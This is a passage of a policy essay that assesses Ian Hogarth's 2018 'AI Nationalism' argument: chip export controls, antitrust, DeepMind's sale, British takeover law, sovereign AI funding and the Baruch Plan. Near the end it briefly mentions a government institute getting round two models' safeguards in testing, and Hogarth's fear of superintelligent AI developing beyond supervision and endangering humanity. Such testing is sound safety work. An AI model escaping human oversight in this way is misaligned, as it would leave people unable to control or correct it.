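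The order does not seem to have damaged Manus much. Its annualised revenue grew from about $100 million at the time of the purchase to about $500 million by June 2026, according to figures from The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). That growth probably explains most of the higher valuation. But Manus could replace Meta's money because China has its own large technology companies and investment funds. A start-up in a smaller country might have more trouble finding domestic buyers.

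### Chips, investment abroad and talent

Hogarth's list omits export controls, which have probably been the most important American policy. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The closest entry on his list is the eighth, on blocking partnerships, but the last four entries all concern protecting or controlling domestic companies. Export controls are meant to hold back a rival, and they reduce domestic companies' sales.

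That cost creates a conflict that Hogarth did not discuss. Letting Nvidia, an American champion, sell to China supports the company but makes it harder to slow China down. American policy has alternated between these goals. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, one of its more powerful models, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

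The United States has also taken a measure close to the eighth entry. In October 2019 it put SenseTime on a list of organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with American technology, and in 2020 it added CloudWalk, which had made the agreement with Zimbabwe. The official reason was their part in the surveillance and repression of the Uyghurs, not competition in AI.

Hogarth wrote about governments keeping foreign money out, but since January 2025 US Treasury rules have also barred Americans from making certain investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. The Treasury reportedly examined an investment that the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark made in Manus before Manus moved to Singapore. In April 2026 China was considering requiring AI companies to get approval before seeking American investment, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Gordon. Two Chinese AI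 developers, Moonshot and ByteDance, had already received warnings. Chinese founders can therefore lose access to American money and chips if they stay in China, but they risk intervention by the Chinese government if they leave.

Governments have both competed for researchers and restricted them. In October 2025 China introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers, as Hogarth would have expected. By contrast, in September 2025 the United States imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visa, which many foreign engineers and researchers use to work there. It did so mainly to protect American workers' jobs, which shows that domestic politics can outweigh competition for talent. The reported ban on the Manus founders was harsher than anything in the essay, but it lasted only a few months and applied to two people in one dispute.

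Politics has also affected academic research. In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, stopped accepting papers from Chinese companies sanctioned by the US, on legal advice. Chinese organisations called for a boycott, and the organisers soon withdrew the rule, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers.

### State ownership

Governments have been more willing to buy stakes in important companies than to take them over. The US government acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants it had already promised. Few people in 2018 would have expected this of a Republican administration. However, Intel had fallen behind Nvidia in AI chips, and the government was at least as interested in having advanced chip factories in the United States as in AI.

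China has since begun using the special management shares that Hogarth described as under discussion. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. The stake is too small to bring in much money, so its purpose is presumably influence.

No government had nationalised a leading AI company by December 2026. The Dutch government came closer than most in a related industry. In September 2025 it issued an order giving itself power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars and other products, but it suspended the order in November.

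The Manus case suggests that nationalisation has been rare partly because governments can influence companies without owning them. China moved Manus from American to mostly Chinese ownership using private investors' money, without buying a share itself. A government that can screen investment, control exports and place large orders already has considerable power over a company. Nationalisation would add the cost of buying the company and the risk that its best researchers would leave.

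### The antitrust prediction

Hogarth made one prediction about domestic policy that was specific enough to be proved wrong. He wrote that antitrust action against Google and Amazon "will not materialise", because the US government would for now care more about its position against China. He quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who had warned in his notes for a Senate hearing that breaking up American technology companies would strengthen Chinese ones.

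The prediction failed within two and a half years. In October 2020 the Justice Department sued Google for illegally protecting its monopoly in search, and in August 2024 a federal judge agreed. The department sued again in January 2023 over Google's advertising technology, and in April 2025 a judge ruled that Google had broken the law there too. The department then asked the court to make Google sell its advertising exchange. In September 2023 the FTC and 17 states sued Amazon, accusing it of using its power over sellers to keep prices high. The judge in the Amazon case set the trial for February 2027.

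The outcome of the search case fits Hogarth's prediction better, since it has not so far broken Google up. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its browser, Chrome. In September 2025 the judge refused, and instead banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026. AI influenced the decision, but not in the way Hogarth had in mind. The judge was more cautious about intervening because he thought chatbots had begun to give Google real competition in search, not because of competition with China.

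In AI, the US government has supported and attacked its technology companies at the same time, whereas Hogarth wrongly assumed that a government would have to choose. The first Trump administration brought the search case against Google while it was cutting Huawei off from chips, and the Biden administration pursued antitrust cases against Google and Amazon while it restricted chip exports to China. The government had alternated between support and attack in its treatment of the oil companies Yergin describes.

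### Public and private spending

Hogarth also expected public spending on AI to become much larger. He thought public and private investment together could grow 10 to 100 times.

Total investment has grown about that much, but companies have supplied most of it. In early 2026 Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta forecast combined capital spending of roughly $490 billion to $520 billion for that year, largely on data centres and chips for AI. That is about 16 to 26 times McKinsey's estimate of $20 billion to $30 billion for 2016. The comparison is rough, because some of the 2026 spending is for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing.

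Public budgets are far smaller. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, about a fifteenth of what Amazon alone planned to spend. In 2025, the European Union offered €20 billion, spread over several years, towards a group of very large AI data centres.

China is a partial exception. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that the Chinese government's capital spending on AI would be about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) that year, more than half of China's total and over twice as much as the big internet companies would spend. In dollars, this is close to the British defence budget that Hogarth used as his example of serious public spending, though China's economy is several times the size of Britain's.

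Elsewhere, companies raised the money before governments had to. A government that wants more AI development can now get much of it by approving data centres, supplying electricity and placing orders, all of which cost far less than a Manhattan Project. This approach also makes governments dependent on companies whose budgets they do not control.

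## DeepMind, the United Kingdom and AI as a global public good

Hogarth believed that countries other than the United States and China could still compete in AI, and he listed five resources they would need. The first was compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. The second was the few hundred researchers able to advance the field, and the third was a large supply of good engineers, mathematicians and physicists. The fourth was adjacent technologies, such as semiconductors and perhaps quantum computing. The fifth was political leaders with time for AI, and Hogarth complained that Brexit was distracting Britain's leaders.

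Hogarth thought Britain and Canada had a good chance if progress depended on a few exceptional people, because they had many for their size, but that the United States and China would win if it took large numbers of competent ones. Exceptional people still matter, but they are hard to keep. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* that in one week of June 2026, Google lost a leader of its Gemini models to OpenAI and John Jumper, who co-invented DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Engineers told Nolan that rivals had offered a great deal of money and that people wanted shares before those companies went public. A small country would struggle to match such offers.

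Hogarth's claim about compute has held up least well. He thought smaller countries could in theory compete "head to head" because leading companies spent only hundreds of millions of dollars on it. But he also linked to an OpenAI analysis that gave reason to think this would not last. It found that the computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months, or growing about elevenfold a year.

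In early 2026 Google's parent, Alphabet, forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, about three times the £45 billion British defence budget that Hogarth mentioned. In June a minister told the House of Lords that Britain was investing £1.6 billion in its own AI capabilities, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That amount equals less than five days of Alphabet's capital spending at the forecast rate.

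The comparison is a little unfair, because Alphabet's data centres also serve billions of users, and training a single model costs far less. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for millions of pounds. Such a model might be useful to hospitals and ministries, but it would not compete directly with the best American models.

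Locating data centres in Britain does not solve the problem either. Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1%, according to research described in the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026). Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through their own management software and could disable the machines from abroad.

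### The sale of DeepMind

Hogarth wrote the essay partly because he thought the British government was getting its AI strategy wrong, and DeepMind was his main evidence. Google bought the company for £400 million in 2014, after DeepMind had built a program that taught itself to play Atari video games but before it built AlphaGo.

Hogarth did not blame DeepMind's founders for selling to Google. He estimated that an independent DeepMind would have had to raise nearly half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018, with no revenue, when few investors made bets of that size. He also thought Google had been an excellent owner. Even so, he found it hard to believe that Britain would not be better off with an independent DeepMind. He asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, whether it could still buy the company back, and whether the price would be $5 billion, $10 billion or $50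 billion.

Hogarth's own account of the finances weakens the case for blocking the sale. Without Google's money, DeepMind might have grown more slowly, or its researchers might have left for Google one by one. The government would have had to replace that money as well as block the sale, and Hogarth did not say whether it should have done so in 2014.

It also had little legal power to stop the sale. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, ministers could generally intervene in a merger on national security grounds only if the target had British turnover above £70 million or the merger gave the companies at least a quarter of some market. DeepMind had almost no sales. *Should we break up Google DeepMind?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that large companies can avoid competition reviews in the same way by buying start-ups before they have much revenue.

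Hogarth doubted that either main party would want to act. Conservative MPs always brought up British Leyland, a carmaker the state rescued in the 1970s with poor results. Labour, then led by Jeremy Corbyn, believed in public ownership but was thinking about railways, water and energy. Clifford disagreed about Labour. People close to its leadership had told him they were seriously interested in radical technology policy, and he thought influencing them might be one of the most effective things anyone in politics could do. Labour's 2019 manifesto partly supports him, since it promised to nationalise BT's broadband network and give everyone free internet access. But the party did not propose buying an AI company, and it lost the election.

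### DeepMind's own attempt to leave Google

DeepMind's founders wanted some independence from the start. Before Google bought DeepMind, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's technology. An ethics board would control any AGI that DeepMind built, according to 9to5Google, but the companies did not disclose the board's members.

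The founders evidently did not think this was enough. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to help DeepMind separate from Google, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. This account comes from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, as summarised in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Google ended the talks in 2021. Two years later it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

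The attempt shows that the people running DeepMind wanted something similar to the independence Hogarth proposed. But independence had become expensive. DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018, so Hoffman's billion dollars would have lasted less than two years. Axios argues that Google's cash is now DeepMind's great advantage because Hassabis, unlike his main competitors, does not have to raise money by selling shares to the public.

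Britain's loss has become clearer since. In August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair, and the person who now runs DeepMind day to day reports directly to Google's chief executive. Several engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to California. Google disputes this, saying that London remains central and DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

### The other British companies and the power to block takeovers

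Hogarth named five more British companies, which he described as independent start-ups, and asked what the government would do if Amazon, Google or Tencent offered billions for one of them. He answered that it would do "nothing".

- **Graphcore**, which designed AI chips, sold itself to Japan's SoftBank in July 2024, reportedly for less than the roughly $700 million that investors had put in.
- **Darktrace**, a cybersecurity company, listed in London in 2021. The American private equity firm Thoma Bravo bought it in 2024 for $5.3 billion.
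- **BenevolentAI**, which used machine learning to find drugs, listed in Amsterdam in 2022 and left the stock market in 2025 after its share price collapsed.
- **Prowler**, which worked on automated decision-making, renamed itself Secondmind in 2020 and turned to software for car engineers.
- **Ocado**, the online grocer and warehouse automation company, was not a start-up at all, as it had been on the London stock exchange since 2010.

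None of them became a domestic champion in Hogarth's sense. The two large foreign takeovers did happen, but the buyers were not the technology giants he had in mind.

By then the government could have stopped both. On 11 June 2018, just before Hogarth published his essay, it cut the turnover threshold for reviewing takeovers in computing hardware, quantum technology and military goods from £70 million to £1 million. It added AI to these fields in 2020. Since January 2022, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 has required buyers to notify the government before they take more than 25% of a company of any size in 17 sensitive fields, including AI. Ministers can block a deal, attach conditions or undo it.

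Ministers have used these powers mainly against Chinese buyers. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. That November they ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker, to sell at least 86% of a chip factory in Wales that it had bought the year before. Hogarth's prediction about reversed takeovers came true in Britain well before China undid Meta's purchase of Manus, though the British case involved ordinary chips, not AI. But the law concerns threats to national security, and ministers did not regard Japanese ownership of Graphcore or American ownership of Darktrace as a sufficient threat. They also cannot use the law to undo the DeepMind sale, because it covers only deals completed since 12 November 2020.

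Blocking the Graphcore sale would probably have achieved little. The company had failed to win enough customers from Nvidia and needed money.

### Britain's attempt at sovereign AI

The government's answer to the shortage of money is the Sovereign AI fund, which the technology secretary opened on 16 April 2026. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026) said Britain had to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". The fund has £500 million, and an independent committee chooses its investments. The fund also offers start-ups time on public supercomputers, visa decisions within one working day and help with the legal costs of becoming a British company. One of its first investments was in Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind.

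This is close to what Hogarth recommended, but on a much smaller scale. The fund invests £1 million to £10 million at a time and gives a company up to a million hours of graphics processor time, according to the UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups*. Ten million pounds is under 3% of what Hogarth thought DeepMind would have needed. A cluster of 100,000 processors, a plausible size for training a leading model, would use a million hours of processor time in ten hours.

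Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, defined sovereignty modestly, as less dependence on others and more leverage over the issues that matter most. Britain would keep welcoming foreign investment and try to make something that other countries could not do without. Kendall hoped this might be chips, and calculated that 5% of the world market for AI chips could be worth $50 billion in the early 2030s. This strategy relies on Hogarth's adjacent technologies, and may be wiser than trying to match American spending on compute.

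Critics have asked how British the programme is. *Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026) used freedom of information disclosures to report that over a third of the businesses supported by the government's main AI fund have American owners. The jobs and skills may still stay in Britain, but foreign ownership leaves the companies open to the foreign decisions that the fund is supposed to guard against.

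Clifford's move to Anthropic became part of this argument. He had written the Labour government's AI action plan, published in January 2025, and chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research. He joined Anthropic at the start of September 2026 to run its international affairs. He first meant to keep the ARIA post but resigned after an MP raised a conflict of interest (*Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, Times Higher Education, 2026). In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, Darling (2026) complained that British start-ups would now compete for public contracts with a man who knew every politician and official who mattered.

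Others want far more money. In *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, Woollacott (2026) reported in September that technology executives had asked for that sum in an open letter. In October the government's science advisers warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" without urgent action, according to Daws (2026) in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*. Hogarth had used almost the same term, "customer state", eight years earlier.

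### The loss of American models in June 2026

In June 2026 Britain briefly lost access to Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, because of American export controls. In the House of Lords, one member said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not an American citizen, and that British dependence on American companies was a threat to national security. Another replied that the American government had acted because of security flaws in the model and had no hidden agenda. According to Westminster Brief, the minister said the models were unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. The American government later lifted some of the restrictions.

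The episode supports the broader worry about dependence, because a foreign government acted for its own reasons and British users had no say. It is not an example of a client state being forced to comply, since nobody was trying to coerce Britain. Hogarth had been more concerned about lost tax revenue than lost access.

The episode also shows that Britain has limited influence. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was one of a handful of organisations that received both models before release. One peer said that the institute had found ways around their safeguards and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The institute has no regulatory power and does not learn how companies train their best models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

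### AI Patriotism and the Baruch Plan

Hogarth wanted national AI programmes to be temporary. He borrowed a distinction from George Orwell's 1945 essay on nationalism between patriotism, a defensive devotion to a place and way of life, and nationalism, the constant pursuit of more power. He thought "AI Patriotism" would be good for smaller countries in the short term. Under this approach, Britain would invest in and protect its AI companies so that it could defend its interests and have "a credible seat at the table" in international negotiations over AI.

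Orwell's distinction between patriotism and nationalism depends on motives, and governments can rarely be sure of each other's motives. British and Chinese ministers who block takeovers are doing the same thing, and both can call it defence. Orwell himself complained that nationalists judge an action by who does it. The distinction works better as a point about a country's size, because Britain could not dominate the world through AI even if it wanted to.

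In the longer term, Hogarth wanted AI to become a global public good, like GPS, the internet's basic protocols or the English language. A non-profit organisation, "some kind of cross between Wikipedia, and The UN", would run it in the interest of all countries. GPS is an awkward example, because the American military runs it and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000.

Hogarth cited OpenAI, then a non-profit, as a step in the right direction. Nine months after the essay, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, and in July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. In October 2025 OpenAI turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider the public interest but can pay its shareholders. The original non-profit kept control and about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI needed money for compute, much as DeepMind had in 2014. Any global organisation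 would face the same costs, and Hogarth did not say who would pay them.

His model for the transition was the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines, and license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no member of the Security Council could veto this. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

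The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, a ban on atomic weapons first and controls later. It was building its own bomb and did not trust an authority in which the United States and its allies would have a majority. It also refused to give up its veto or allow such intrusive inspections. The Americans would not give up their monopoly in return for only a promise, and tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

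The same problem of who gives up what first would arise with AI. The United States was the only country with the bomb when it made its offer in 1946, whereas Hogarth wanted organisations such as DeepMind and OpenAI to lead. Google owned DeepMind, and neither organisation could commit a government to an agreement. Clifford noted that the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang had also called for global government of AI, through "a world constitution and a world political system". Clifford was not optimistic about either Zhao's proposal or Hogarth's.

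National programmes may also make cooperation harder, because they give companies, officials and voters a stake in the competition and prompt other countries to start their own programmes. Britain shows signs of this. Kendall rejected a pause in AI development, arguing that it would betray British talent and interests and leave the technology for other nations to exploit. Any country in a race could make the same argument. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, partly because the declaration contained too little on national security.

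Hogarth's best reply would be that weak countries are ignored. Britain persuaded both the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and its testing institute gives it expertise that other governments want. But that influence came from the summit and the publicly run institute, and owed little to protecting companies. It is also limited. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to seek worldwide safeguards, but needs the United States and China to agree.

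A group of smaller countries might do better. Researchers at the University of Oxford propose that Britain develop advanced AI with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, on the model of CERN or Airbus. Only the CERN model looks like a step towards a global public good, because the European physics laboratory publishes its results for everyone. European governments backed Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers.

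### Hogarth's later views and roles

By April 2023, when he published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* in the Financial Times, Hogarth had become much more worried about the race itself. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent system that could develop without supervision and might make humans obsolete or extinct. The competitors he described were mainly companies, and he wrote that he could no longer invest in those that contributed to the race. He proposed that governments ban work on such systems everywhere except in a highly secure facility, "the Island". This is closer to the Baruch Plan than anything in the 2018 essay, because one authority would control the dangerous work and everyone else would have to stop.

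Two months later the British government put him in charge of its new AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It took the name AI Security Institute in February 2025 to reflect a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, according to SC Magazine UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, last updated that month, lists his term as ending on 9 December 2025. It is unclear whether he stayed on.

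Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. He sold that stake and several others at their June 2023 value so that he would not profit from events after his appointment. But he continued to work at Plural, an investment firm he co-founded in 2021, and moved it away from Britain while he was chair, according to City AM's *AI Safety Institute*. The move seems inconsistent with his argument that Britain should keep its AI industry at home, though a firm can still invest in British companies from abroad.

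Hogarth ended the 2018 essay by promising to write more soon about international organisations that could counterbalance AI nationalism. He does not appear to have published that piece, or a reassessment of the essay as a whole. His 2023 article comes closest, but it conflicts with the essay in a way he has not resolved in print. In 2018 he wanted Britain to build up its own AI companies even though he expected competition between countries to speed up the development of AGI, and by 2023 he thought that speed was the main danger.
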